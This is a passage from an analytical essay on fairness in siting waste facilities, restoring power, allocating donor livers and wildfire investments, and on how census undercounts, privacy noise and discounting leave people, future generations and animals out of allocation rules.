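- Taking on a risk should be as voluntary as possible without holding up a site indefinitely, and the developer should have to prove that the site is suitable.
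- Benefits should accompany any risk that remains.

The first principle rules out an unconditional veto, and according to the chapter, widely dispersed authority "guarantees failure". Finland's experience suggests that this is too strong, at least where one council holds the only local veto. The Finnish project may not be timely in the chapter's sense, since Posiva describes it as more than 40 years of work. But the American approach of concentrating authority in Congress has taken about as long and produced no repository.

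The second principle suggests making less waste before looking for somewhere to put it, and the chapter recommends banning land disposal or charging heavily for it. The third is difficult to apply to a single repository, because one place has to host it. A country could still share the burden by putting the next unwanted facility in a different region, or by making the people who use the electricity pay the host.

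### Consent from people with few alternatives

A poor community may agree to a facility because it has no other way to get jobs or a clinic. Suppose two villages would suffer equally from a repository, and households in each would accept it for a tenth of their annual income. If household incomes are $100,000 in one village and $20,000 in the other, the first would ask for $10,000 per household and the second for $2,000. An auction that gives the facility to the lowest bidder, one of the schemes O'Hare says economists have proposed, would send it to the second village. Everyone would have consented, but that village would get the repository because it is poorer, as it would under an unweighted cost-benefit analysis.

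Refusing to accept a poor community's consent can also harm that community. O'Hare reports that residents of Skull Valley, an economically depressed part of Utah, strongly supported a temporary storage site for spent nuclear fuel. State politicians opposed it because they feared that the waste would never leave, and the Interior Department denied permits. The site was never built, so the residents lost the income it would have brought, and the politicians who blocked the project did not have to replace that income.

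One remedy is to set the payment in advance instead of through bidding. If every volunteer would receive $10,000 per household, a planner could choose between the two villages on safety grounds or by lottery, and the poorer one would gain more if it were chosen. The government could also pay for basic services such as a clinic wherever the facility goes, so that no community has to accept waste to get them. O'Hare also recommends paying for independent consultants, since communities often distrust information from the developer.

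### Neighbours without a vote

A community that consents freely may still be accepting harm that falls on others. In 1995 more than 72 per cent of voters in Deep River, the Ontario town next to the Chalk River laboratories, approved a plan to take low-level radioactive waste from the south of the province. The council had asked for 15 years of guaranteed employment at the laboratories and C$8.75 million to diversify the economy. A year earlier, 80 per cent of voters in five nearby municipalities had opposed the proposal.

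Brubaker points out that the people downstream and downwind, who were most likely to suffer from a leak, had no vote in the deciding referendum. Deep River was upstream and upwind. This resembles the siting of coal plants near county and state borders, except that here the host formally consented. The town and the government never agreed on the job guarantee, and the waste stayed in the south.

In Riley, Alberta, 77 per cent of voters would have accepted a hazardous waste facility, but most residents of the surrounding county voted against it and the province stopped looking there. The Mescalero Apache in New Mexico promised to share the benefits of a storage facility for spent nuclear fuel but gave their neighbours no vote. The state's politicians got the Senate to stop funding the federal studies. The tribe later voted to go ahead with private companies, but nobody built the facility.

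The same difficulty has now arisen at Revell. Dryden, a regional service centre with about 7,000 residents, has no hosting agreement, although the NWMO, in its own assessments, expects significant social and economic effects there. In October 2026 Dryden's council asked the government not to fast-track the project. The council did not oppose the repository itself, but the mayor complained that the NWMO had not properly addressed the effects on the city. The small settlement of Dyment is much closer to the site, yet it was not one of the two hosts whose consent the NWMO required. Melgund Recreation's *Melgund and Revell Area Nuclear Waste Managment Information Centre and Library* puts Dyment's community hall less than 10 kilometres from the site, compared with about 40 for Ignace.

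Brubaker would let each affected "community of interest", including people along the transport routes, vote separately, and would allow the facility only if a majority in every community agreed. Counting all the votes together would be another headcount, in which a city of 100,000 could easily outvote a valley of 500. Separate votes protect the valley, but each one adds another chance of refusal. If six communities each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all six would agree only about 26 per cent of the time.

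Brubaker rejects a veto for every individual as unworkable and relies on property law to protect an outvoted household next to the facility. Canadian courts can stop a project before it hurts anyone if it poses a real and substantial risk of harm that money could not repair. An individual could then block a project over a grave risk but not over a trivial one. But going to court costs money, and a judge may disagree with the household about how serious the risk is.

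### Where a refused facility goes

A refusal can protect one community by moving the burden to another. In January 2026, residents of rural Colleton County, South Carolina, were fighting a proposed data-centre complex the size of 1,200 football fields and the gas plant and pipeline that would power it. About 23 per cent of the county's residents are poor, and 41 per cent are Black or Latino. The Center for Health Journalism reports that the developers had already failed to build a similar complex in a whiter, wealthier area.

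This one case doesn't show how often displacement happens. Cheaper land or a better power supply might have drawn the developers to Colleton anyway. In Holtzman's rough figures, poor neighbourhoods resisted data centres more often than wealthy ones, which is a reason not to assume that the poor always give in. But if opposition in the richer area did push the complex to Colleton, counting the first dispute as a success for local consent leaves out the harm to people in Colleton.

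Suppose ten counties are equally suitable for a facility and a developer picks one at random. Each has a one-in-ten chance of getting it. If six of them gain a veto and use it, each of the other four has a one-in-four chance. If those four have more people living near their sites than the six did, the expected total harm also rises. Siting software that excludes places with a history of successful opposition would shift the risk in the same way, even if it counted everyone in the remaining counties accurately.

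Sometimes a refused facility is not built anywhere, and the burden stays with people who never agreed to keep it. When O'Hare wrote in 2011, nearly all American spent nuclear fuel was still at the reactors that had produced it. Communities near those plants could not veto storing it there decades longer than the government had promised.

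## Power restoration, wildfire shutoffs and donor livers under optimisation

A community can take years to decide whether to host a repository, but a utility has to send out repair crews within hours of a storm, and nobody votes on which street gets its power back first. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) explains that utilities generally repair the high-voltage backbone first, then make repairs that restore a lot of load quickly, with priority for hospitals, water plants and other critical services. Choosing the repairs that restore load fastest is an optimisation problem that software can solve very well.

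### Who gets power back last

Suppose one crew has four faults to repair and wants to minimise the total hours customers spend without power. The best method is to divide the number of customers each repair would reconnect by the hours the repair would take, and start with the highest figure.

| Fault | Customers without power | Hours to repair | Customers per hour | Power back after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
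| Town | 1,200 | 4 | 300 | 4 hours |
| Suburb | 600 | 3 | 200 | 7 hours |
| Village | 400 | 5 | 80 | 12 hours |
| Valley | 60 | 6 | 10 | 18 hours |

The total is 14,880 customer-hours. If the crew went to the valley before the village, 60 customers would get power 5 hours sooner and 400 would get it 6 hours later. That would save 300 customer-hours but add 2,400, raising the total by 14 per cent. Going to the valley before anywhere else would raise it by 84 per cent.

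Maximin doesn't help here if it is applied only to hours without power, because with one crew somebody waits 18 hours whatever the order. A dispatcher who kept records of earlier storms could let the village and the valley take turns being last.

Places at the end of a long line also have more wire per customer, so there is more to break and repair. Power flows outwards from the substation, so if a line is broken both at a village and in a valley beyond it, repairing the valley's fault first would reconnect nobody. The valley would have to wait for the village's repair under any rule.

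New faults can make the wait much longer. If a fault affecting 100 customers appears every two hours and takes two hours to fix, it scores 50 customers per hour, and the crew will never reach the valley while such faults keep coming. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) addresses this by dividing the territory so that each crew can expect an equal share of current and future faults. This allocates crews by number of faults, so a sparsely populated district with ten faults gets as much attention as a crowded one with ten. The workloads still aren't quite equal, because a rural crew has farther to drive.

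### What fairness cost on a test grid

Mao and colleagues compared rules for restoring power on a standard 33-node test network, which has one substation and 32 points where customers draw power. Six broken lines split the network into seven areas, some of which have solar panels, batteries or a generator. Ten workers have 24 hours, starting at 8 a.m., to do 205 crew-hours of repairs. The model sets the order of repairs and how the available power is shared.

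The benchmark plan minimises cost, counting $73 for each megawatt-hour supplied and $2,000 for each one that customers need but don't get. Since the penalty is the same everywhere, the plan weights areas by their electricity demand rather than their population.

The fairer plans apply the α family of rules to the average share of its demand that each node receives over the day. Each node counts once, whatever its size. Mao and colleagues define the price of fairness as the percentage of delivered energy that a plan gives up compared with the benchmark. For maximin it was 5.8 per cent, but the cost rose by 52 per cent. The two figures differ so much because most customers have power under either plan, and the cost depends mainly on the few who don't. Judging from the prices, the benchmark left about 4.8 of roughly 74 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, and maximin left 8.8.

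| Plan | Extra cost | Unmet demand (MWh) | Share of demand met at the worst-off node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | None | 4.8 | 29% |
| α from 0.25 to 1 | 54% | 9.0 | 38% |
| α = 2 | 88% | 11.5 | 58% |
| α = 5 | 75% | 10.6 | 58% |
| Maximin | 52% | 8.8 | 58% |
| α = 1, 2 or 10, with extra cost capped at 25% | 8.6% | 5.5 | 42% |

Maximin, the strongest form of fairness, cost less than any of the uncapped plans with a moderate α. Suppose the crew can give either five more hours of power to a node that draws 1 megawatt or four more hours to a node that draws 10 megawatts. If the two nodes are otherwise equally well supplied, a rule that counts shares of demand favours the small node, which gives up 40 megawatt-hours to gain 5. Maximin ranks the two options equally, provided both nodes are already better off than the worst-off one. Mao and colleagues break such ties by choosing the lowest-cost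 plan, so the large node gets the power. The plan with α = 2 cost more than maximin and did no more for the worst-off node, but it made service slightly more even across all the nodes.

Mao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every node the same demand. The energy lost then rose or stayed level as α increased to maximin. The table also shows that most of the increase in lost energy had already appeared at α = 0.25, where aversion to inequality is low. This suggests that much of the increase came from counting nodes instead of megawatt-hours, a choice of units that a designer could easily make without noticing.

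The capped plan is probably the most useful for a utility. It raised the share of demand met at the worst-off node from 29 to 42 per cent for 8.6 per cent more money, and that node received more than it did under α = 1 without a cap. Raising the cap to 40 or 50 per cent made no difference. A planner who had seen only the uncapped results might have concluded that any improvement would cost at least 50 per cent more.

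### Repairing a line or sharing the power

The worst-off customers under the benchmark plan were in Area 6, which has low demand and no power source of its own. They went 17 hours without electricity. The maximin plan moved their line up to third in the repair order. The first three repairs take ten workers nine and a half hours (95 crew-hours), and Area 6 got power after ten hours.

A different way of sharing power could not have achieved this, because there was no working line to carry it. After a 17-hour blackout, an area can receive at most 7 hours of service out of 24, or 29 per cent, even if its demand is fully met from then on. After a ten-hour blackout, the maximum is 58 per cent. The alternatives were to repair the line sooner or to install a generator or battery in Area 6 before the storm. However, the earlier repair caused some customers in Area 2 to lose more power between 5 and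 11 p.m., when solar output had fallen.

Once areas are reconnected, how power is shared among them also matters. Mao and colleagues tested another rule that multiplies each node's unmet share of demand by a vulnerability score from 1 to 5 and minimises the largest product. In two versions with the same repair schedule, the model kept a node with a score of 5 fully supplied during the evening shortage and cut more from two neighbours with scores of 1. The scores were random, so the result illustrates how the rule works but is not evidence about real communities.

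On its own, the vulnerability rule cost 76.4 per cent more than the benchmark and left the worst-off node with about 37 per cent of its demand. Mao and colleagues then required every node to get at least three-quarters of what it would get at α = 2. This raised the extra cost to 76.5 per cent and gave the worst-off node 58 per cent of its demand, as much as under maximin. Without that requirement, the program had selected the cheapest of several plans that served the vulnerable equally well, and that plan happened to serve another node badly.

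The two aims sometimes conflict. Suppose two nodes each need one unit of energy, only one unit is available, and their vulnerability scores are 2 and 1. Maximin gives each node half, while the vulnerability rule gives the first two-thirds. If a broken line limits the first node to two-fifths, the best result under both rules is to give it that much and the second node the other three-fifths. Repairing the line helps the more vulnerable node, but the planner must then choose between the rules.

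### A limit on the gap between income groups

Real dispatchers often don't know where the power is out. After Hurricane Michael in 2018, officials in Tallahassee, Florida, often decided where to send crews by the number of repair requests from each area. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration*, found that areas with ten requests or fewer had outages 34 per cent longer than the rest, and that poorer areas tended to wait longer. The number of requests from an area can differ a good deal from the number of people there.

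Jiang and colleagues built a system that learns a better repair order. It first predicts a range of repair times for each area. They adjusted these ranges separately for low-, middle- and high-income areas, because predictions are less reliable where past repair times vary more, and a learning system tends to put off jobs whose length is uncertain. The system then learns by trial and error in simulation which area the repair team should visit next. It is trained to minimise the average outage across areas while keeping the gap in outages between income groups within a limit. The gap is roughly the average number of hours by which one group's outages would have to shift to match another's.

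| Order of repairs, in simulation | Average outage | Largest gap between income groups |
|---|---|---|
| The city's actual order | 57.5 hours | 17.3 |
| Nearest area first | 53.3 hours | 16.4 |
| Best earlier learning system | 47.5 hours | 10.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues' system | 45.8 hours | 8.7 |

The new system was both faster and fairer than the others. Jiang and colleagues did not test it without the limit, however, so the results don't show whether the limit slowed it down. They also set the limit at 8, and the average result exceeded it. The table does show that the city's order was far from the best achievable on either measure, so the city could have reduced the gap without making people wait longer on average.

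Like minimising the Gini index, a limit on gaps between groups can reward making one group worse off without helping the other. The goal of a short average outage discourages this, but the limit doesn't. The limit also doesn't protect a remote area whose residents have high incomes, because their long wait is averaged with the mostly short waits of the rest of their group.

### Wildfire shutoffs in Texas

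Power lines can start wildfires, so some American utilities switch off lines in dangerous weather. Burying a line removes the risk but costs several million dollars a mile, so utilities have to choose which lines to bury. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues modelled that choice in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, for five days in June 2021 on a synthetic grid resembling the one that serves most of Texas. Texan utilities had not historically used such shutoffs, so the modelled outages are hypothetical.

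Pollack and colleagues set out to test Justice40, a Biden administration policy that aimed to direct 40 per cent of the benefits of certain federal investments to disadvantaged communities. To identify these communities, they tried the official federal index, which marks each census tract as disadvantaged or not, and a social vulnerability index from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They interpreted "benefits" either as money spent or as the reduction in outages.

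| How the model spends $1 billion | Demand unmet, all Texans | Demand unmet, Indigenous Texans |
|---|---|---|
| No spending | 1.22% | 2.52% |
| Smallest total outage | 0.33% | 0.97% |
| 40% of money to tracts on the federal index | 0.35% | 1.07% |
| 40% of outage reduction to those tracts | 0.45% | 1.41% |
| 40% of money to tracts on the CDC index | 0.37% | 1.18% |
| 40% of outage reduction to those tracts | 0.37% | 0.88% |
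| Smallest loss for the worst-affected ethnic group | 0.49% | 0.75% |
| The same, with 40% of outage reduction to tracts on the CDC index | 0.45% | 0.75% |

Three of the four index-based policies left Indigenous Texans with more unmet demand than minimising total unmet demand did, and the fourth helped them only slightly. Pollack and colleagues attribute this to the "curse of aggregation". Indigenous people make up less than 5 per cent of the population even in the tracts where their share is highest, so a tract's average mostly reflects other residents.

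Suppose an index marks a tract as disadvantaged if more than 20 per cent of its residents are poor. A tract has 4,000 residents, of whom 200 are Indigenous, and 15 per cent of the others are poor. Even if all 200 Indigenous residents were poor, the tract's poverty rate would be 19.25 per cent, so the tract would not qualify. More accurate data would not help, because the average is already correct.

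The indices also combine many kinds of disadvantage. One Texas tract was in the 99th percentile for the risk of a power line starting a fire but only the 52nd for poverty, and none of the indices marked it as vulnerable. Pollack and colleagues tried a version of the federal index based on wildfire risk within Texas, and it did no better. That fits their explanation, but their version measured how fires spread, whereas the shutoffs depended on where fires might start.

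Averaging is probably not the only cause. Spending per Indigenous person rose under the policies, but their outages did not fall. The model counts half the cost of burying a line as spending on the people at each end, though the line can supply customers far beyond them. Many lines in the affected areas were also expensive to bury, so the money covered fewer of them.

### What group averages hide

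The rule that protected the worst-affected group reduced outages for Indigenous Texans from 0.97 to 0.75 per cent of their demand. The last two rows of the table show that its effect on total outages depended on how the model broke ties. Both plans achieved 0.75 per cent, but one left 0.49 per cent of total demand unmet and the other 0.45. Pollack and colleagues minimised the total only after the model had fixed which lines to bury, so the first plan left more demand unmet than a better choice of lines would have.

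Indigenous people are less than 1 per cent of the Texan population. If they use 1 per cent of the electricity, then even under the better plan other Texans lost about 55 units for each unit that Indigenous Texans gained. On average, Indigenous Texans gained 0.22 percentage points and everyone else lost about 0.12. These averages don't support the usual defence of such a trade, which is that each person who gains has far more at stake than each person who loses.

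But an average for an ethnic group can mislead in the same way as an average for a tract. If everyone in the group shared the loss equally, a loss of 0.97 per cent over five days would leave each person without power for about 70 minutes. In the model, the outages are concentrated in parts of north and west Texas, so some people may lose power for days while most lose none. The model assumes that everyone at a node loses the same share of their power, whatever their ethnicity, so the Indigenous figure is high because of where Indigenous Texans live. Their neighbours in those thinly settled places do just as badly. An objective with a term for each place would protect all of them, and would avoid the legal doubts that Pollack and colleagues raise about using race in public investment.

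### Donor livers after 2020

Simulations are good for comparing rules because they can run the same storm on the same grid under each one. Mao and colleagues used this approach to prove that a better plan existed for Area 6, at least within the model. But simulations can't show whether crews will follow the plan, whether the damage reports will be right, or how people will change their behaviour once they know the rule. Answering those questions requires studying a rule in use, such as the American system for sharing donated livers, which had a major change in February 2020.

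Until then, the system offered livers within 11 regions, and how ill patients had to be to get a transplant varied between regions. The new policy offers livers within circles centred on the hospital where the donor died. For patients with chronic disease whose need is most urgent, the first round of offers covers 150 nautical miles (about 170 miles). For sudden liver failure, it covers 500 nautical miles. *Changing Dynamics in Liver Allocation* (2025) reports that the number of transplants rose, the sickest patients had better access, and national sharing increased by 558 per cent. Livers also travelled farther.

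A circle of fixed size contains many more people in some places than in others. In *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*, Tanaka, Wehby and colleagues (2025) contrast Philadelphia, where the circle takes in the whole mid-Atlantic region, with Salt Lake City, where it covers mostly empty country. They divided the sickest patients with chronic liver disease into three groups by the population within 150 nautical miles of their transplant centre, and counted those who died or became too ill for a transplant within 30 days.

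| Population around the centre | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Middle | 22.0% | 12.1% |
| High | 22.2% | 16.2% |

Outcomes improved for all three groups, but least for the low group, where few people lived nearby. After adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were and how busy the centre was, Tanaka and colleagues found that the odds of death or dropout under the new policy were 1.68 times as high in the low group as in the middle group. Before the change the ratio was 1.20, which could easily have been chance.

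This is good evidence of a gap under the new policy, but weaker evidence that the circles caused it. The statistical ranges for the two ratios overlap, and Tanaka and colleagues did not directly test whether the gap had grown. The pandemic also began within weeks of the change, although they got similar results from later years. They found no clear gap among patients with sudden liver failure, who have the larger circle, but there were only 749 of these patients after the change, too few to rule out a large gap.

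The likely mechanism is that suitable livers become available less often where fewer people live. Suppose one becomes available every two days in one circle and every ten days in another, and the second has proportionately fewer patients. Someone in the second circle with a week to live may die even with nobody ahead of them in the queue. The rule doesn't add up benefits or favour large groups, but it puts sparse places at a disadvantage because it uses the same radius everywhere. Tanaka and colleagues note that earlier simulations had pointed to this problem with small circles, so in this case the modelling was useful as a warning.

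These results are about transplant centres, not rural patients themselves. A farmer who joins the list at a Philadelphia hospital is in the high-population group, and many rural people never join a list. Rinella, Charlton and colleagues (2024), in *Current Burden of and Geographic Disparities in Liver Mortality*, found that ten states, nearly all of them fairly rural, had no liver transplant centre. Deaths from liver disease ranged from 18.4 per 100,000 people in Utah to 65.9 in New Mexico. They say their findings show the limits of what any allocation policy can do, and are not a criticism of the existing one.

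They also report that the states with the most liver deaths sent away more livers than their residents received, while residents of the states with the fewest received over twice as many as they gave. This comparison appears to leave out livers that stayed in the donor's state. With those included, their figures imply that New Mexicans gave about 60 livers and received 59, and that people in Utah gave about 90 and received 97. Some states do have a real imbalance, such as Alabama, which gave about 186 and received 93, but this doesn't explain why New Mexico has so many liver deaths.

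The dispute is therefore partly about which stage of the process to fix. Tanaka and colleagues want the next revision of the policy to account for population, which could mean larger circles in sparsely populated areas. Livers would then spend longer in transit, at greater expense. *State-Level Geographic Disparities in Liver Transplant Access* (2026) still lists distance and local mismatches between supply and demand among the concerns of regulators and transplant organisations. A larger circle might save a patient already on the list in Salt Lake City. But Wyoming has no transplant centre, and a larger circle would not help residents who can't afford the trips to another state needed to get on a list.

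## People and other beings missing from the count

Changing how a transplant list ranks patients won't help someone in Wyoming who can't afford to get onto it. Likewise, changing how a rule adds or compares terms won't help anyone who has no term in it. In the siting example, the facility takes 0.1 points from each of 100,000 city residents or 8 points from each of 500 valley residents. The table shows what happens if the planner's database has no records from the valley.

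| Rule | Site with complete records | Site with no valley records |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Valley | Valley |
| α = 2 | City | Valley |
| Maximin | City | Valley |
| One term per place | City | Valley |
| Veto for the valley | City | City, if residents hear of the plan and can object |

Without those records, the calculated loss at the valley site is zero, even if the facility kills everyone there. Raising α makes no difference because the extra weight multiplies zero. People can hold a veto whether or not they appear in the database, but a deer or someone who will be born in 3026 cannot use one.

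If the count misses only some residents, the effect depends on the rule. Maximin keeps the facility by the city as long as there is one accurate valley record. At α = 2, the planner could miss 247 of the 500 residents and still make the same choice. The sum rule depends on every resident, so an undercount can change its result whenever the totals are close.

### Undercounts

Census agencies estimate their own errors by surveying a separate sample of households and checking whether the census counted the same people.

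| Census | Net undercount, whole country | Net undercount, selected group or region |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | No significant error | 5.64% of American Indian and Alaska Native people on reservations |
| Canada, 2021 | 3.1% | 8.0% in the Northwest Territories |
| Australia, 2021 | 0.7% | 6.0% in the Northern Territory |

The US Census Bureau (2022) also found that it had overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.64 per cent. If the valley were a reservation with 1,300 residents, its true loss would be 10,400 points, and the sum rule would put the facility by the city. An undercount of 5.64 per cent would reduce the recorded loss to about 9,800 and move the facility to the valley. The same error would not change the facility's location if the valley had 500 residents or 2,000.

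Remoteness explains only part of the pattern. The American census also missed a net 4.99 per cent of Hispanic people and 1.48 per cent of renters, many of whom live in cities. In Australia, the undercount was higher outside the state capitals in 2021 but higher inside them in 2016. However, the survey used to check the American census leaves out Remote Alaska, so it can't measure the undercount in some of the country's most isolated settlements.

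The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2021 Census overcount and undercount* puts the net undercount of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people at 17.4 per cent. Nearly half of this comes from households that never replied. The bureau estimates how many people live in these households but leaves their Indigenous status blank, so they count towards their town's population but not towards the Indigenous total. A controller that counts heads would therefore miss far fewer people than the 17.4 per cent suggests, while one that allocates money by Indigenous population would use a figure that is 17.4 per cent too low. The bureau's *Conclusions and observations* reports that an independent panel was disappointed that the rate had not fallen despite more effort and investment.

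Canada's 2021 census tables have no population figures for 63 Indigenous reserves and settlements, up from 14 in 2016. Statistics Canada's *Incompletely enumerated reserves and settlements* lists 38 where census staff could not finish the count, often because of the pandemic or forest fires, and 25 that did not give permission. Some of those 25, such as Kahnawake near Montréal, are close to large cities, and they are missing from the tables because they had the power to refuse. But software that reads a blank as zero would treat all 63 as empty land, including Oxford House 24 in Manitoba, which had 1,955 residents in 2016.

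Where censuses are old or coarse, planners often use population grids, which divide a country into small squares and estimate how many people live in each. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five of these grids at 307 dam sites in 35 countries. They compared the number of people the authorities reported resettling with each grid's estimate for the area the reservoir later flooded. The grids' estimates were 53 to 84 per cent lower than the reported numbers.

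The makers of several grids replied that most of these people were misplaced rather than missing. Their models often treat lakes as fixed, so they can misplace the residents of a village that now lies under a reservoir. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* reports that differences between the datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the water. Since the grids all depend on censuses, this agreement doesn't show that they match the true count. Misplacement is still plausible, and the researchers who ran the test have since added a note, published by Aalto University, that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. An error of five kilometres hardly affects a national total, but it could matter a great deal to a controller deciding which side of a levee to flood.

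### Records of people who use a service

Administrative records can leave people out even when every entry is correct. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 sick residents. One has a clinic, and 900 of them attend. In the other, the nearest clinic is three hours away and 300 attend. A controller that divides 12 nurses in proportion to attendance gives the first district nine and the second three. If the distant clinic then has to open for fewer hours and attendance falls to 200, the next allocation will give the second district about two.

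Tallahassee officials used repair requests to judge where the power was out, and those requests had a similar weakness. In 2020 Togo's government began using mobile-phone records to find poor people in rural areas and send them cash. This method was quick during a pandemic, but it could not identify anyone without a phone account of their own.

Giving aid to everyone in a poor district doesn't require a record of each person. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* finds that targeting whole districts or other units tends to be more efficient than choosing individuals when budgets are small, data is expensive and inequality is high. The administrator still needs to know which districts are poor, and can learn this from a random sample of all residents but not from a survey of clinic patients.

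### Privacy noise

More detailed data can also put small groups at risk. Quinterno (2026), in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, gives the example of a census block with one Asian American household. Publishing exact figures for the block would reveal that household's answers, but withholding the figures would leave the town without the data. One older solution was to swap the household's record with that of an otherwise identical household of a different race in the next block. This kept the town's total right but put the household in the wrong block.

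The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after tests showed that linking the 2010 census to commercial data could re-identify more than 52 million people, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The method adds random noise to the published figures to hide whether any one person's record was included. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For a single count, a standard way to achieve this is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.2, the factor is 1.22 and the average error is 5 people.

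One person changes a count by one whether they live in a hamlet or a city, so the noise needed to hide them is the same size in both.

| True count | Average error | Error as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.005% |

An error of 5 would not change where the facility goes in the siting example, but it could easily change whether ten children get a school bus. Noise can also make small groups look larger. If random noise of plus or minus 3 turns a true count of 1 into −2 or 4, and the agency publishes negative counts as zero, the average published figure is 2.

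*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* finds that the strength of the privacy guarantee has little effect on whether to target people or units. But its model gives every unit the same population, so the noise added for privacy affects them all equally. If a hamlet of 50 competed with a town of 50,000, an error of 5 people would shift the hamlet's recorded poverty rate by 10 percentage points and the town's by 0.01.

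In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned such noise, including swapping, from the Census Bureau's new statistics. The bureau must instead make the figures coarser, for example by rounding them or merging areas, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that people had come to see noisy statistics as less accurate and trustworthy, but concedes that the permitted methods can reduce the data available, especially for small areas and groups. Quinterno notes that 59 per cent of North Carolina's municipalities have 2,500 residents or fewer.

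Merging areas does less damage to a plain headcount than noise does, because the combined total is right, but it can be much worse for a rule that uses per-head burdens. If the agency merged the valley with the city, a planner would see only a tiny average loss, much as an average hid Indigenous Texans in the vulnerability indices. With noise, the planner would still know that about 500 people lived in the valley.

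Weaker privacy could also increase undercounts, because people who fear the government may not answer the census. The bureau has also scaled back its preparations for the 2030 count. It cut its 2026 field test from six sites to two, in South Carolina and Alabama, according to Connecticut Public's *A major census test faces cutbacks* (2026). The cancelled sites included tribal lands in Arizona. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau had also reduced or dropped 10 of the 19 activities it had planned to test.

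### One wrong record

Maximin protects the valley even if most of its residents are missing from the data, but it is very sensitive to a single false entry. If a clerk drops a zero and records one city resident's well-being as 1 instead of 10, maximin puts the facility and its whole burden in the valley, just as it would if that resident really were at 1.

With a fallback of zero, the Nash rule normally puts the facility in the valley. But if the database wrongly lists one valley resident at 8 instead of 10, a loss of 8 would leave that person at zero. The product would then be zero too, so the facility would go to the city. The sum rule uses only the losses, so this error wouldn't change its answer. An error in one person's loss could change the total by at most 10 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

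Discarding the lowest 1 per cent of records as probable errors would delete all of the valley's residents, who are only 0.5 per cent of the population. Using the average of the worst-off 1 per cent would be safer. That average would be about 6 with the valley site and 9.9 with the city site, and the clerk's mistake would change either by only about a hundredth of a point. People could still exploit the rule by lying about how badly off they are, but many of them would have to lie to change the outcome.

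### People not yet born

Nuclear waste can harm people thousands of years from now. They may greatly outnumber the living, so counting them equally would protect them well. But economic appraisals usually discount future effects. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a death in 1,000 years counts for about one 21,000th of a death today.

Shrader-Frechette (1993), in *Burying Uncertainty*, cites government researchers who estimated from past leaks that each American waste site could cause 12 cancers and 116 genetic deaths per century. Over 10,000 years, that would be 12,800 cases. (The book's figure of hundreds of thousands of cancer deaths per site does not follow from these rates.) Discounting at 1 per cent reduces the total to about 128, the same as if the leaks stopped after a century.

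Another approach is to leave future people no worse off than they would have been without the waste. In the paired essays of *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management*, Cochran and Bodde (1983) agree on this general aim but disagree about what it requires. Cochran argues that a fair decision needs some way to consult everyone it affects. Since nobody can consult the unborn, Cochran concludes that each generation should try to leave the earth as it found it. For nuclear waste, this means the risk to future people should be no greater than if the uranium ore had stayed in the ground.

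Cochran illustrates the standard by imagining that engineers could turn the waste back into the original ore and bury it in identical rock, which would make the risk the same as before. Real waste is much more dangerous than ore at first, so a repository has to contain it especially well for roughly the first 2,000 years. By a crude measure, the longest-lived waste becomes about as toxic as the ore after roughly 10,000 years.

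Comparing the risk from the waste with the risk from the ore it came from does not require a planner to guess how many people will live in the future or what they will want. It also stops the present generation from using its own cheap electricity to justify a risk to others. But it compares only total risk. If the ore came from ten districts and all the waste went to one, the total risk to future people could stay the same while people in that district faced much more danger than before.

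Bodde objects to judging waste separately from other dangers. If someone is smoking on a railway track as a train approaches, we should warn them about the train first, and for Bodde the train is climate change. A waste standard strict enough to end nuclear power might lead to more coal burning, which could do future people greater harm. There is also no natural point to stop improving a repository, because engineers can always make a barrier thicker. Bodde's argument is good if the alternative really is coal, since the same future people would bear both risks, but it is weaker if the main benefit of nuclear power is cheaper electricity today.

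Shrader-Frechette would postpone the decision by keeping waste in monitored, retrievable storage for about a century, with the host community's agreement. Future people could then still choose a better treatment if one is developed. At a site in Kentucky, officials said plutonium would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but it travelled two miles in less than ten years. That site held low-level waste without canisters, so it is weak evidence about a modern repository, but it shows how badly experts can misjudge what happens underground. The drawback of monitored storage is that future people must remain able and willing to look after the waste, whereas permanent burial would require less work from them but leave them less choice.

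### Animals

Cost-benefit analysis usually includes animals only through their effects on people. A cow has a market price, and analysts can ask how much people would pay to keep otters in a river. If nobody owns or cares about an animal, analysts give its suffering no weight.

Leaving out people and other beings tends to make remote places look emptier than they are. Suppose the valley site would also take 0.2 points from each of 50,000 wild animals, while the city site would affect hardly any. If a point counted the same for an animal as for a person, the total loss in the valley would rise from 4,000 to 14,000 and the facility would go to the city. If it counted for a tenth as much, the total would be 5,000 and the facility would stay in the valley. The choice changes at a weight of 0.6. Nobody knows the right weight, but leaving animals out amounts to setting it at zero.

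Planning law mostly protects habitats and species rather than individual animals. England's biodiversity rules require many developers to increase the value of habitats by 10 per cent, as measured by a score based on features such as area and condition. A developer can destroy a meadow and create a better one elsewhere, and the score has no separate term for the animals that die in between.

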